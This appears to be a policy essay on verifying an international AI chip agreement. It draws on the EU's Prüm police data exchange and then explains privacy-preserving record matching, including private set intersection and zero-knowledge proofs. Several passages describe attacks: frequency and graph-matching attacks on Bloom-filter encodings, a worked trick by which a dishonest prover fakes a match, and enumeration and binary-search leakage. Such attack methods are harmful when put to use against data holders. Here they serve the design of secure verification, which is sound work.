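A no-hit for a chip's serial number is suspicious, but it does not prove cheating. Someone may have miscopied the number from the shipping document, or the chip may never have arrived. The verifier would have to investigate the no-hit much as a detective investigates a hit. In general, a hit is a lead that needs confirming, and a no-hit is reliable only to the extent that the records searched are complete.

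## What went wrong in how the police system was governed?

In January 2007, the Dutch posted a disk of 2,159 DNA profiles to the Crown Prosecution Service in England for the 2008 trial. According to Toom, it took a year to reach the official in charge of the national DNA database. Automated searches ended that kind of delay. Most of the later failures came from how governments set up the system, used its results and decided to enlarge it, rather than from the software.

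### Ten years late

Few states were ready when the deadline passed in August 2011. Six months later, most still could not exchange any of the three kinds of data, according to Statewatch, a civil liberties group. In October 2012 the European Commission (2012) counted 18 states exchanging DNA data. *Police Information Exchange*, a study for the European Parliament (Vavoula, 2020), reports that 14 states were exchanging fingerprints and 13 were exchanging vehicle records that month. Nine years after the deadline, Greece and Italy were still not exchanging any data.

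The Commission sent formal warnings to five states. In July 2021, four years after opening proceedings against Italy, it took the country to the EU's Court of Justice (Wahl, *Commission Launches Action against Italy for Non-Compliance with Prüm Legislation*). At the end of that year, Italy was still missing from all three lists of participating states in the Council of the European Union's *statistics and reports on automated data exchange for 2021* (2022). The notices of readiness that the Council has on file from Greece and Italy both date from 2022.

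When the Council asked states in 2011 why they were late, they cited technical problems 23 times, staffing 18 times and money 13 times. But a year earlier, the Council's working party had called national laws and government decisions "a constant nuisance" and suggested the problem needed political pressure more than technical help. Both explanations are probably right. Greece, Ireland and Italy had no DNA database, or no law to govern one, when the EU adopted the rules. The EU had in effect given them three years to create one, and the financial crisis then hit all three hard. This is a fair excuse for missing the 2011 deadline, but a weaker one for still being late in 2020.

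A similar delay would ruin an AI agreement. If the computing used to train leading models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a million-fold in ten years. Most governments would also have to build a chip register from nothing, so a state that wanted to stall could cite the same technical and financial problems as the Europeans did. Its partners would struggle to tell whether those problems were real.

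### Matches that led nowhere

*The light's at the end of the funnel!* (Taverne and Broeders, 2015), an evaluation of the Dutch DNA exchange with other Prüm countries, includes this case among its success stories. In July 2010, a man raped a Swedish tourist in Amsterdam. His DNA matched nobody in the Dutch database or in those of the eight countries then taking part in the exchange. In October 2012, a bulk comparison with France matched it to a French citizen. His profile did not enter the Dutch database until January 2015, apparently because the police took a long time to trace him, and a prosecutor asked for a prison sentence that August.

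Taverne and Broeders also followed all the Dutch matches from 2010 to see how many proved useful. Toom reports the numbers at each stage, from which the last column follows:

| Stage | Matches | Share of all matches | Share of Dutch stains matching a foreign person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matches | 2,020 | 100% | |
| Dutch stain matches a person in a foreign database | 568 | 28% | 100% |
| Dutch authorities request legal assistance | 138 | 6.8% | 24% |
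| Prosecutors pass the reply to the police | 86 | 4.3% | 15% |
| Match contributes to a prosecution | 37 | 1.8% | 6.5% |

The 1.8% that critics usually cite makes the system look worse than it was. The 2,020 matches include pairs of stains, which may link two crimes but identify nobody, and pairs of profiles from known people. They also include Dutch suspects who matched foreign stains, which would mainly help the foreign police. For a Dutch detective with an unsolved crime, the relevant figure is 6.5%, which is easy to confuse with the 6.8% of all matches that led to a request. Vavoula applies the court figures to the 3,876 useful matches the Dutch got between 2008 and 2016, although Taverne and Broeders measured only 2010. Toom more carefully estimates that if the 2010 rate had held, those 3,876 matches would have led to about 230 prosecutions.

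Most of the losses came early, with 430 of the 568 useful matches never leading to a request for assistance. The Dutch database's custodian first judges whether a match is relevant and reliable. A prosecutor then considers whether the law allowed the police to keep and exchange the profile, and whether the crime is serious enough to pursue. Some matches concern closed cases, and some come from a victim or an investigator. Others involve people whom the authorities had cleared, but whose profiles stayed in the database because nobody ordered their removal. Some countries treat these last matches as unlawful and won't use them even in cases of serious violence.

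Toom therefore sees the drop-out partly as evidence of careful checking. The Dutch may also be stricter than most because their follow-up is handled by prosecutors rather than by the police, as in most of the EU. Toom found no similar study from another country, so nobody knows whether the Dutch figures are typical.

Counting prosecutions also leaves out some of the benefit. Belgium's DNA exchange with France and the Netherlands identified 994 people whose DNA Belgian police had found but who were not in the Belgian database. And prosecutions don't always succeed. In 1996, somebody killed a young woman whose body was found in the Dutch village of Lottum. Fourteen years later, DNA from the case matched a man in the German database, but a court in Cologne acquitted him because he had been living with her, which explained why his DNA was on her body.

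Careful checking can't be the whole explanation, though. The totals don't separate the matches that a prosecutor rejected for good reason from those that nobody followed up. An official involved in overseeing the system told Toom that follow-up was its big problem. The new 48-hour deadline for core data will help only a little, because it applies to the state answering a request. Three quarters of the useful Dutch matches dropped out before the Dutch had sent one.

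Rivals checking each other's AI chips would probably have the opposite problem. The verifier would have few suspicious results and a strong incentive to pursue them, and the delays would come from the prover.

### Too few statistics to judge it

Supporters of the Prüm system usually defend it with solved cases, but a few dozen of these do not show how often the system works, how much money it costs, or how much privacy people lose. By 2016 the connected databases held the DNA profiles of about 6.1 million known people. Some of the solved cases are impressive. After someone killed an elderly couple in Vienna in 2015, the Austrian police found the killer's DNA but no match in their own database. A search in the Netherlands led them to a suspect, whom police arrested in Germany. The suspect confessed to another murder in Sweden and an attempted murder in Salzburg.

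The 2008 rules require each state to compile statistics every year so that the EU can evaluate the exchange regularly. After an extensive search, Toom found only one public document with totals for the whole system. It listed 20,719 DNA matches, 2,553 verified fingerprint matches and 260,253 successful vehicle searches for 2011. Researchers who wanted the fuller annual figures had to apply to the Council, which could refuse. A few national authorities, including the Dutch, published their own match totals.

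The fuller figures would not have settled the matter either, because they count matches, not results. In October 2013, national experts discussed whether to count only the matches that could help an investigation, but postponed the decision. The Council of the European Union still described the question as unresolved in its compilation for 2021.

Without better figures, outsiders could not check what governments told them. In June 2020, a Home Office minister assured the British parliament that a British DNA sample had a one-in-a-billion chance of falsely matching a foreign investigation. The minister did not say how many false matches had occurred, and the figure would be much less reassuring if it described a single comparison rather than all the comparisons made for a sample.

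In the system's defence, the value of a DNA database is hard to measure even within one country. Toom describes two American studies of whether offenders commit fewer crimes once the police have their DNA. One found a small deterrent effect for robbery and burglary but a 20 to 30% rise in reoffending for other crimes. The other found a fall in crime, especially among violent offenders. But counting how many matches the police confirmed, how many requests other states answered and how many innocent people the police arrested would have been much easier, and Toom recommends publishing all three figures.

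The EU had a chance to improve the figures when it revised the system. Deloitte, which studied possible reforms for the Commission, considered having the requesting state report back on whether a hit had proved accurate. According to Vavoula, it dropped the idea as too complex. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, later recommended that the system's statistics include the accuracy of hits. Toom concluded in 2018 that nobody could yet say whether the benefits of the exchange justified the intrusion.

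### Acting on unconfirmed hits

The 2008 rules require states to validate a DNA match and assess its value as evidence. These checks are the main safeguard against arresting the wrong person. Toom reports that some states requested or released personal details based on six or seven matching loci without doing these checks properly.

The evidence for this is thin. Toom's conclusions about careless practice elsewhere depend heavily on interviews with five professionals, three of whom worked for the Dutch prosecution service. But other researchers heard something similar from the custodian of one national database, who said that countries with police-run databases wanted every match immediately, while the custodian's own office refused to report matches with only six loci.

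The two approaches reflect different legal systems. Some countries treat a DNA match as evidence for a court, so it has to meet a high standard before anyone reports it, while others treat it as a lead for detectives, who expect to discard many of their leads. Either approach can work within one country, but it is dangerous when one country's detectives pass on a tentative lead and officials in another treat it as proof. To limit the harm, Toom suggests barring extradition where a DNA match is the only evidence.

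Britain set up an independent oversight board when it joined the exchange. Prüm II requires an expert to confirm each biometric match, which should make practice more consistent, but without a count of wrongful arrests it will be hard to tell whether the change has worked.

In an AI agreement, the corresponding danger would be a public accusation. A government looking for an excuse to leave could announce an unexplained no-hit before anyone had checked the serial number for a typing error.

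### More data before the old data had proved useful

Parliaments had little influence on the original system. Seven governments negotiated and signed the treaty before their parliaments debated it. The Dutch parliament, for example, debated it only after the government had signed. When ministers agreed in 2007 to bring most of the treaty's police provisions into EU law, they decided that the existing technical solutions "must remain unchanged". The European Parliament had to give its opinion in a hurry, and complained that nobody had assessed the likely effects or evaluated the treaty so far. Some of the people Toom interviewed thought this criticism too harsh, because national parliaments still had to approve the treaty before it took effect.

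In July 2018, when several states had not yet connected, the Council invited the Commission to consider widening the system's scope. This led to Prüm II, which added facial images, police records and a role for Europol.

The European Commission argued that police could not keep up with criminals because criminals crossed borders more easily than information did. It cited a finding that more than 70% of organised crime groups were active in more than three member states, and said no state could close the gaps alone. It also pointed out that national police already collected the new types of data, and that a revision would align the old rules with newer data protection law.

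The EU evaluated the existing system too late for the findings to determine whether it should be expanded. The evaluation, nearly fifty pages long, is in the Commission's impact assessment of December 2021. It appeared together with the proposal to expand the system, more than three years after the Council had asked for a wider scope, and the Commission still lacked good figures on what became of the matches. Critics who say the EU expanded the system without evaluating it are therefore overstating the problem slightly.

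*Dancing in the Dark*, an article on how the EU prepared the reform, criticises the Commission's public consultation. The Commission invited comments online for eight weeks in 2020, ran a twelve-week questionnaire in early 2021, and held technical workshops. Few people replied, which the Commission attributed to the technical nature of the subject. The Commission also listed the research for Deloitte's study among its consultation activities, although Deloitte treated the reform mainly as a question of costs and benefits. The Commission's 2020 notice presented the effects on fundamental rights as entirely positive.

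Critics took part but had little effect. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, opposed the exchange of facial images and warned of "biometric mass surveillance". The European Data Protection Supervisor objected that connecting the police exchange to the EU's migration databases was a political choice that the Commission was presenting as technical. According to *Dancing in the Dark*, the Commission's assessments mention few of these objections and do not seriously answer them.

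The Commission was entitled to reject the objections it heard, so the outcome alone doesn't prove that the consultation was a sham. The optimistic account of fundamental rights is better evidence of bias, because it left out risks that other experts readily identified. Vavoula, for instance, points to US government tests in which facial recognition produced more false matches for Black people, particularly Black women. The reform did at least go through the full legislative procedure, which gave the European Parliament an equal say with the Council.

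Adding facial images could also cause delays like those of 2011. When the EU began planning the change, some states had no central database of facial images. Vavoula warned that the new rules would oblige those states to build one, as the original rules had done for DNA.

A second system based on Prüm developed outside the EU's control. A group of south-east European countries agreed to exchange police data under rules modelled on Prüm. The group included four EU members (Austria, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania) and several countries outside the EU, such as Serbia and Albania. In October 2019, the Commission opened proceedings against the four EU members. The dispute was over whether they could make such an agreement without the EU. The technology was apparently not at fault, since Toom describes the second system as more modern than Prüm.

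An AI agreement would face similar pressure to expand. Once a system for checking chips existed, governments would soon want to use it to check training runs, and perhaps to enforce export controls or gather industrial intelligence. States that expected this might refuse to join even a narrow agreement.

### Britain and the missing suspects

Britain began exchanging DNA data in July 2019, but it let other countries search only the profiles of convicted people. Most of its partners also allowed searches of suspects' profiles. The Council had made Britain's participation conditional on a review of this policy by 15 June 2020, and could have ended the exchange if the review did not happen.

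Britain also wanted to exchange fingerprints. In May 2020 the European Parliament asked the Council to keep Britain out of the fingerprint exchange until it guaranteed data protection and full reciprocity (Wahl, *EP Rejects UK Plans to Join Prüm Dactyloscopic Data Exchange*). On the day of the deadline, the British government gave way and promised to share suspects' DNA profiles from England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Four days later it added Scotland. The Council of the European Union's *Prüm Decisions* (2020) sets 3 August as the starting date and records that British fingerprint exchanges would include suspects from the beginning.

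The Home Office explained its decision in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *Prüm* (2020). It argued that because few rape cases end in a conviction, the profile of a man whom British police had only suspected of rape might help to solve a case abroad. It added that British law limited how long the police could keep such profiles, and that they made up only about 2% of the database at any time. Statewatch (2022) instead attributes the decision to EU pressure and "secretive policy changes". The government did announce the change publicly, but only on the last possible day.

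The European Parliament's complaint was reasonable in principle, since British police could search for foreign suspects while withholding data on their own. But the exchange had not obviously favoured Britain. In its first year, Britain got about 12,000 initial hits for its own investigations, while its nine partners got about 41,000 from British data. Britain has one of Europe's largest DNA databases, so even a restricted search produced many matches.

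The EU was also asking Britain for something that not all its own members provided. According to Vavoula's survey of the rules in June 2020, Cyprus and Portugal did not open suspects' DNA profiles to searches either, and Finland and Romania did not open suspects' fingerprints. But Britain faced a Council decision and was negotiating its future relationship with the EU, so it was easier to pressure than an existing member.

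The dispute also shows the limits of the European Parliament's power over the exchange. Since a Court of Justice ruling in September 2016, the Council has had to consult the Parliament before a new state connects. The Council consulted it about British fingerprints, and the Parliament objected. Britain then agreed to share suspects' data, which met the main objection, and the Council went ahead without consulting the Parliament again. But the Parliament's members had also wanted data protection guarantees and a settled legal relationship with Britain first.

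Britain originally presented its decision to share only convicted people's data as a protection for its citizens. Its partners saw it as a failure to contribute, and under that pressure Britain dropped the protection within a year. The same could happen in an AI agreement if one government gave its companies more confidentiality than another did. Each side could plausibly argue that the other was getting more than it gave.

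### Which failures could technology fix?

Technology could solve much of the counting problem. Under the direct links, one state's total of requests sent did not always agree with another's total of requests received. In the vehicle exchange for 2021, the numbers of searches and replies differed slightly because of "unknown system failures". The new router can count requests and replies from the same log. It can't track what happens after a match, so the states would still have to report how many matches proved correct and how many led to a conviction.

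The router should also shorten some delays, though it would have done little for a country that had no database to connect or no law allowing one.

Software could also enforce some of the checking by blocking any request for someone's name until an examiner had recorded a confirmation, but it could not verify how carefully the examiner had looked. It also could not decide whether an old burglary deserved a detective's time, so much of the drop-out would remain.

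Better technology may even make it harder to keep the system's scope from growing. Vavoula considers it an advantage of the router that other countries could join more easily. But as each new partner or type of data costs less to add, expense will restrain expansion less, and only the law can limit it.

Unequal sharing is the failure that technology is least able to fix, because governments choose which records to include. Even a protocol that compared records accurately and in complete secrecy would not have stopped Britain from withholding its suspects' profiles.

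## How can two states compare records without showing them?

Police who search another country's DNA database reveal the profile they are searching for. A state asking about a rival's AI chips would want to hide which serial number it is checking, and the rival would want to hide the rest of its register. Some cryptographic methods can hide both. Simpler methods protect less, but several official bodies rely on them.

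### Hashes and guesses

A hash function turns a record of any length into a code of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same record always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the record. Two states could therefore hash their serial numbers, exchange the codes and look for any that appear on both lists.

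Hashing doesn't hide records that someone can guess, because anyone can hash a guess with the same public function and look for a match. Suppose a manufacturer's serial numbers have 13 digits, so there are ten trillion possibilities. A good graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second, so it could hash all of them in about 17 minutes. A state could then look up each hash on its rival's list and read off the serial number. The search is even shorter if the numbers follow a pattern, such as a factory code and a production week. Names are easy to guess too, since anyone can get a list of common ones.

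The usual remedy is a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation so that nobody without the key can test a guess. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters* (Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher, 2009) describes the standard arrangement. Two data holders agree on a key, hash their records with it and send the results to a third party, who finds the matches without being able to read the records.

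Both data holders need the key to hash their own records, so either could also hash every possible serial number and recognise the codes on the other's list. A third party therefore has to compare the lists. It must keep both lists to itself, and neither side may give it the key. Medical researchers can ask a university or a statistics office to do this, but rival states would struggle to find anyone they both trusted.

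### Matching names with different spellings

Ordinary hashing works only for exact matches. SMITH and SMYTH produce unrelated codes, even if one is a clerk's misspelling of the other. Schnell and colleagues solved this with a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0.

Their method first splits each name into overlapping pairs of letters. With a dot for the blank at either end, the pairs are:

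- SMITH: ·S, SM, MI, IT, TH, H·
- SMYTH: ·S, SM, MY, YT, TH, H·

The names share four pairs. The Dice coefficient measures this overlap as twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in the two names, which here is 2 × 4 / (6 + 6) ≈ 0.67.

Each data holder then hides the pairs by using two hash functions to turn each pair into two positions in a row of 30 bits, and setting the bits at those positions to 1. For example, the pair ·S sets bits 1 and 5 for both names, while YT, which occurs only in SMYTH, sets bits 2 and 3. The filter for SMITH has 11 ones and the filter for SMYTH has 10, with 8 in the same positions. The Dice coefficient of the filters is 2 × 8 / (11 + 10) = 0.76. This differs from the 0.67 for the pairs themselves because different pairs sometimes set the same bit, which happens less often in longer filters.

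In practice, the hash functions also use a secret key, and a third party compares the filters. Schnell and colleagues tested 500-bit filters on two German administrative databases, each with about 15,000 people. Matching records by filter worked about as well as matching them by plain name.

A code that preserves similarity also preserves clues to the original data. A common pair of letters sets the same bits in many filters, so an attacker can compare how often each bit is set with how often each pair occurs in ordinary names. *Pattern-Mining based Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filters for Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* reviews the early attacks. One identified only four of 20 common names in a patient database. Another identified the 934 most frequent of 7,580 German surnames, and an extension of that attack recovered 44% of the hidden values. A fourth reached 76.8%, but the attacker had to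 know every setting of the encoding.

Their own attack needs only a plain list of similar names and none of the settings. Suppose a database contains Maude, Mary, Max, John and Joan. MA is the only pair of letters in three of these names, so if bits 5 and 13 are both set in the same three filters, they must stand for MA. Likewise, two bits that are set together in only the other two filters must stand for JO. The attacker now knows that those two filters are John and Joan, but not yet which is which.

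*A Graph Matching Attack on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, by Vidanage, Christen and colleagues, describes a later attack that uses similarities between whole records. Names differ in how many other names they closely resemble, so an attacker can map which encoded records resemble one another, make the same kind of map from a public list of names, and match the two.

By 2026, this kind of attack had defeated every standard encoding except one, a scrambled version of the Bloom filter. *Breaking BAD?* (Armknecht and Schäfer, 2026) then broke that one too, identifying up to 91.6% of the records in its tests. The paper proposes a replacement that resists all known attacks, although it still reveals how similar the closest records are. The replacement may remain secure, but another encoding in this field was broken within a year of publication.

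The highest attack success rates depend on a well-informed attacker. *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) found that Bloom filters gave the least privacy of the methods it compared, but it assumed an attacker with the same data and settings. That assumption is harsh for a hospital database, but a foreign intelligence service might come close to meeting it.

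A register of serial numbers can avoid these weaknesses because it needs only exact matches, but they would be harder to avoid in a query about whether two AI models are nearly the same.

### Filters in police and tax work

Software called ADEP produces the coded names in EPRIS, the EU's index of police records. It can match different spellings of a name, such as Thomas and Tomas, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS, the German research institute that developed it. The pilot version used codes based on Bloom filters (Kriegel, Restel and colleagues, 2024, *Secure Information Discovery between Public Security Authorities Using a New Pseudonymization Approach*).

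France, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Spain and Europol ran the pilot from July 2017 to December 2018, with 1.5 million euros in funding from the European Commission. The final tests used real police data. The Council of the EU's *Evaluation report of EPRIS-ADEP pilot* (2019) reports success at every stage. But the participants were testing whether the system worked and suited police officers, so the pilot's success is little evidence that the codes would withstand an attack.

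The Prüm II Regulation calls it important that neither member states nor Europol can reverse the codes. This looks hard to guarantee, because the requested state has to encode its own index with the same secret settings as the incoming query. A dishonest official there could presumably encode a long list of names and see which one matches the query. *Analysis on Rolling Re-Pseudonymization without Accessing Plaintext Data* (Peitzsch, Restel and Meissen, 2025) recommends changing the secrets often, which makes it harder to collect enough codes for a frequency attack but does not stop someone who has the current secrets.

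Control of the settings is also a political question. The plan for a second pilot had Europol managing them. The EDPS, the EU's privacy watchdog, complained in its *Opinion on a prior consultation requested by Europol* (2022) that the plan left unclear how Europol would do this and how far it would follow the states' instructions. The draft rules for the full system offered a "strict" and a "tolerant" search without defining either, according to the EDPS's *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Decision* (2026), and did not specify how to calculate the quality of a match. European police can probably accept some vagueness here, but a state under suspicion could use it to blame an awkward result on the matching rule.

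The EU's financial intelligence units, which investigate money laundering, exchange filters of a different kind through FIU.net, using a method called ma3tch. An agency puts all the suspects it has selected into a single filter and sends it to its partners. Each partner then checks its own suspects against the filter on its own computer. The sender finds out about a match only if the partner asks for more information. FCInet, a network for financial investigators, also uses ma3tch.

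A filter would suit a verifier that did not want to reveal which chips it knew about. But anyone who holds a filter can test as many guesses as they like in private. The sender's main protection is to let some unrelated names through on purpose. It can set the filter to pass as few as one unrelated name in 1,000 or as many as one in seven. Suppose a filter contains 500 suspects and a partner runs a million names through it. At a rate of one in seven, about 143,000 unrelated names pass and hide the suspects. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 1,000 pass, so up to a third of all the names that pass are real suspects.

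False matches give much less protection to a chip register. Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips and its rival has a list of 110,000 serial numbers that includes all of them. With a false-match rate of one in 1,000, the filter would pass the 100,000 declared chips and only about ten others, so the rival would know almost exactly which chips were declared.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the records they have in common without revealing their other records. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1980s, according to *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2025). One of the oldest solutions adapts the Diffie-Hellman method, which computers use to agree on secret keys over the internet. The adapted version works like a keyed hash for which each side holds only half the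 key.

Suppose a verifier has found the serial numbers of chips A and B in shipping documents, and the prover's declared register contains chips B and C. The calculation for comparing the two lists uses arithmetic modulo 23, which means dividing every result by 23 and keeping the remainder, so 64 becomes 18. It uses only eleven numbers: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18. The product of any two of these, modulo 23, is also on the list, and such a set is called a subgroup of order 11. Because 11 is prime, raising two different numbers on the list to the same power, from 1 to 10, always gives different results.

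1. Both states use the same public hash function to turn serial numbers into numbers on the list. Say that A becomes 3, B becomes 2 and C becomes 13.
2. Each state chooses a secret power. The verifier chooses 2 and the prover chooses 3.
3. The verifier raises its numbers to its own power, which gives 3^2 = 9 and 2^2 = 4. It sends 9 and 4 to the prover.
4. The prover raises these to its power. 9^3 is 729, which leaves 16, and 4^3 is 64, which leaves 18. It returns 16 and 18 in the same order.
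5. The prover also raises the numbers for its own chips to its power. 2^3 is 8, and 13^3 is 2,197, which leaves 12. It sends 8 and 12 in random order.
6. The verifier raises these to its power. 8^2 is 64, which leaves 18, and 12^2 is 144, which leaves 6.
7. The verifier now has 16 and 18 for its own chips, and 18 and 6 for the prover's. Only 18 is in both pairs. It belongs to chip B, so B is on the register and A is not.

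The method works because the order of the powers makes no difference. Squaring a number and then cubing it gives the same result as cubing it and then squaring it, so chip B ends up as 18 in either order.

The verifier learns that the register contains one other chip, but not its serial number. The prover learns that the verifier asked about two chips, but not which two or whether either matched, so it can't work out which of its shipments a spy or customs officer has noticed. A manufacturer could compare a whole list of sales with the register in the same way, and the country would not learn which chips were on the list.

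With numbers this small, either side could discover the other's power by trying all ten. Real systems use groups with around 2^256 elements, where no known method lets an ordinary computer find the power. A large quantum computer could find it, so states that wanted to keep their registers secret for decades would need a newer way to compare them.

Guessing also becomes harder. If the verifier suspects that a certain serial number is on the register, it can hash the number but can't raise the result to the prover's secret power. It has to send the guess to the prover as part of a query, and the prover can limit the number of queries it accepts. Enough permitted queries could still reveal a lot of information.

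### Learning less, or more, than the matches

A small change to step 4 reduces the answer to a count. If the prover shuffles 16 and 18 before returning them, the verifier still finds one match but can't tell which of its chips matched. A manufacturer that had sold 100,000 chips into a country could learn that 3,000 were missing from the register without learning which ones. *PrivacyGo* (2025) applies private intersection to measuring the effect of advertising, for which businesses want similar totals.

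Two states could also restrict the answer to yes or no. In a variant called circuit PSI, for every result, the comparison gives each side a share that is meaningless on its own. The two sides then calculate with the shares and reveal only the final answer, such as whether more than 1% of the chips on a list are missing. Circuit PSI can answer almost any question about the overlap, but it usually takes more computing than a method built for one purpose.

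Labelled PSI attaches extra information to each match. The prover encrypts a message for every chip, and the verifier gets the decryption key only for chips it already knows about. If the message were the chip's address, the query and the follow-up would become a single step. A prover that wanted to approve each follow-up would not accept this.

Verslype and colleagues designed a version for a government body that links tax, health and other records about citizens. Several agencies supply records, but only the body collecting the results learns anything, and it receives the details of matching records under pseudonyms. The agencies don't even learn how many records matched. The design depends on the collector not conspiring with any of them, so it again requires a third party.

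These methods can also handle inexact matches, though at a much higher cost, because the two sides have to compare many more combinations.

### If one side breaks the rules

The three-chip example assumes both states follow the steps. A dishonest prover could make chip A appear to be on the register without learning its serial number.

Suppose the prover knows that chip B has the number 2 and guesses correctly that the 4 it received came from B. In step 4 it should return 16 and 18, but it returns 18 and 12, which are 4^3 and 4^5. In step 5 it sends 8 and 9, which are 2^3 and 2^5, as though they were its two registered chips. The verifier squares these and gets 18 and 12. Both match, so the verifier concludes that both A and B are on the register. This trick works just as well with very large numbers.

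A hit is the reassuring answer for a chip, so a prover has good reason to fake one. Cryptographers call a protocol "semi-honest" if it is secure only when both parties follow the rules, and "malicious" if it remains secure when one of them cheats. Rivals would need the second kind. The trick with chip A depends on using two different powers in step 4, so the verifier could block it by requiring proof that the prover used the same power throughout.

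This stronger protection need not make the comparison slow. Pinkas and colleagues published PaXoS, a fast protocol with malicious security, in 2020. According to Verslype and colleagues, the fastest current protocols use vector oblivious linear evaluation, which replaces most of the slow exponentiations with simpler arithmetic. In 2022, Rindal and Raghuraman used it to compare two lists of about a million records in under half a second, with semi-honest security. Even the Diffie-Hellman method would take only a few minutes for lists of that size, so speed should not be a problem for a chip register.

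### Commitments, proofs and sealed hardware

A commitment fixes a set of records without revealing them. A state hashes its register together with a long random number and gives the resulting code to its rival. The rival can't test guesses about the register, because it would have to guess the random number too. If the state later reveals both, the rival can hash them again and confirm that the register hasn't changed. A Merkle tree lets the state reveal one record at a time. The state hashes each record separately, then hashes the codes together in pairs until only one remains. With a million records, checking any one of them against the final code takes about 20 further hashes. Two states could exchange commitments to their chip declarations before either revealed any part of them.

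A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the chip example, where all arithmetic is modulo 23, a prover can use one to show that it raised both 9 and 4 to the same secret power, 3, to get 16 and 18. It first picks a second secret number, say 4, and sends 9^4 and 4^4, which are 6 and 3. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 2, and the prover answers with 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The verifier then checks that 9^10 equals 6 × 16^2 and that 4^10 equals 3 × 18^2. Both sides of the first equation are 18 and both sides of the second are 6, so the proof succeeds. The answer doesn't reveal the secret power, because the verifier doesn't know the second secret number. A prover that had used two different powers could satisfy at most one of the eleven possible challenges, and with a full-sized group its chance of success would be negligible.

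Proving simple arithmetic like this takes little computation, but proving claims about AI models takes far more. According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), proving that a particular model produced a particular output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. A proof about a whole training run would be a far larger task.

A trusted execution environment relies instead on hardware, a protected part of a processor whose memory the computer's owner can't read. The processor hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Two states could write a comparison program together, check the signature to confirm that the processor was running it, and send in their encrypted records. The program decrypts the records inside the protected area, so it can handle misspelt names or complicated rules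 at close to normal speed. But both states have to trust the processor. Its owner can still watch which parts of memory the program uses, which may reveal something about the records. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem. Rivals would find it especially serious, since each would suspect a processor designed in the other's country.

### Trials between official bodies

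Public institutions have compared disguised records on a large scale, usually within a single country. Armknecht and Schäfer cite a Brazilian project that used Bloom filters to link official records of around 114 million citizens. An Australian project linked the health records of more than a million patients from over 100 healthcare providers. Swiss and German researchers have also used Bloom filters. An American project linked about seven million health records with hashes.

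These methods have been used less across borders. Apart from the police pilot and the financial networks, the main example is a laboratory that the United Nations set up in 2022 for national statistics offices, including those of the United States and Britain. The offices tested privacy methods on trade figures, which suit such a test because one country's recorded exports should match another's recorded imports. In the same way, a chip manufacturer's sales should match a buyer's register.

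All these partners wanted the comparison to succeed. Christen, Schnell and Vidanage (2025) point out in *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* that most methods for linking disguised records assume the parties may be curious but are not malicious. They found that even under that assumption, an organisation can learn sensitive information from data it receives legitimately, and employees of different organisations may share what they know. No rival states appear to have tested such a method on records that one of them had a strong reason to falsify.

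### Making the inputs true

These methods compare only what the two sides enter, so none would reveal that a secret data centre's chips were missing from the register. Secrecy may even help the prover hide chips, because inspectors who could read the register might notice that a site listed too few chips for its electricity supply. The verifier can cheat too, by filling its list with guessed serial numbers to find out which ones exist.

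Certified inputs partly solve the problem of false records. Someone with less reason to lie approves the records first, and the protocol rejects any record without that approval. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) uses Merkle trees for this purpose. For chips, the manufacturer could sign each serial number when it sells the chip. The verifier could then ask only about chips that exist, and the prover could not add fictitious ones to its register.

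Signatures alone don't stop the prover from leaving out a real chip. To catch an omission, the manufacturer would have to commit to a complete list of the chips it had shipped to the country, and the prover would have to account for every one. The check would then be as complete as the manufacturer's records, and would still miss smuggled or secretly made chips.

Training runs and test results are harder to certify, because the records usually come from the prover's own computers. Someone would have to certify the logs at the time the computers wrote them. A signature added a month later would show only that the logs had not changed since they were signed.

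## How much do yes/no answers give away?

Private set intersection can hide everything except the answers, but several answers combined can reveal much more than each does alone. Suppose a state holds between 0 and 1,048,575 AI chips and will reply truthfully to any question of the form "do you hold more than X?" A rival can work out the exact number from twenty replies, however good the cryptography.

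The rival halves the range each time. If the state holds 700,000 chips, the first three questions go like this:

| Question | Reply | Remaining range | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 524,287? | Yes | 524,288 to 1,048,575 | 524,288 |
| More than 786,431? | No | 524,288 to 786,431 | 262,144 |
| More than 655,359? | Yes | 655,360 to 786,431 | 131,072 |

Ten yes/no questions leave 1,024 possible totals, and twenty leave only one. Seven might well be enough for a military planner, since they narrow the total to a range of 8,192 chips.

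*McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) calls this "functionality-inherent leakage", which is whatever someone can infer from the correct output of a secure protocol. The paper presents software that takes a description of a calculation and looks for the inputs that reveal the most. Given a standard puzzle in which two millionaires compare their wealth without revealing it, the software found the halving method. The attack works only if one attacker can ask repeatedly or several attackers pool their answers, so allied states could divide the twenty questions among themselves.

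This kind of leakage has a limit, because each yes/no reply gives away at most one bit of information. Nineteen replies can form only 524,288 different patterns, so no set of nineteen questions could always identify the correct total among 1,048,576 possibilities. Negotiators can therefore calculate in advance the most that a given number of replies could reveal.

### Asking about every record

A state can't narrow down serial numbers by halving, because each question covers only one chip. But a state with unlimited questions could ask about every possible serial number and rebuild the register from the yes answers. Security researchers call this enumeration, and they have done it to some of the world's largest messaging services.

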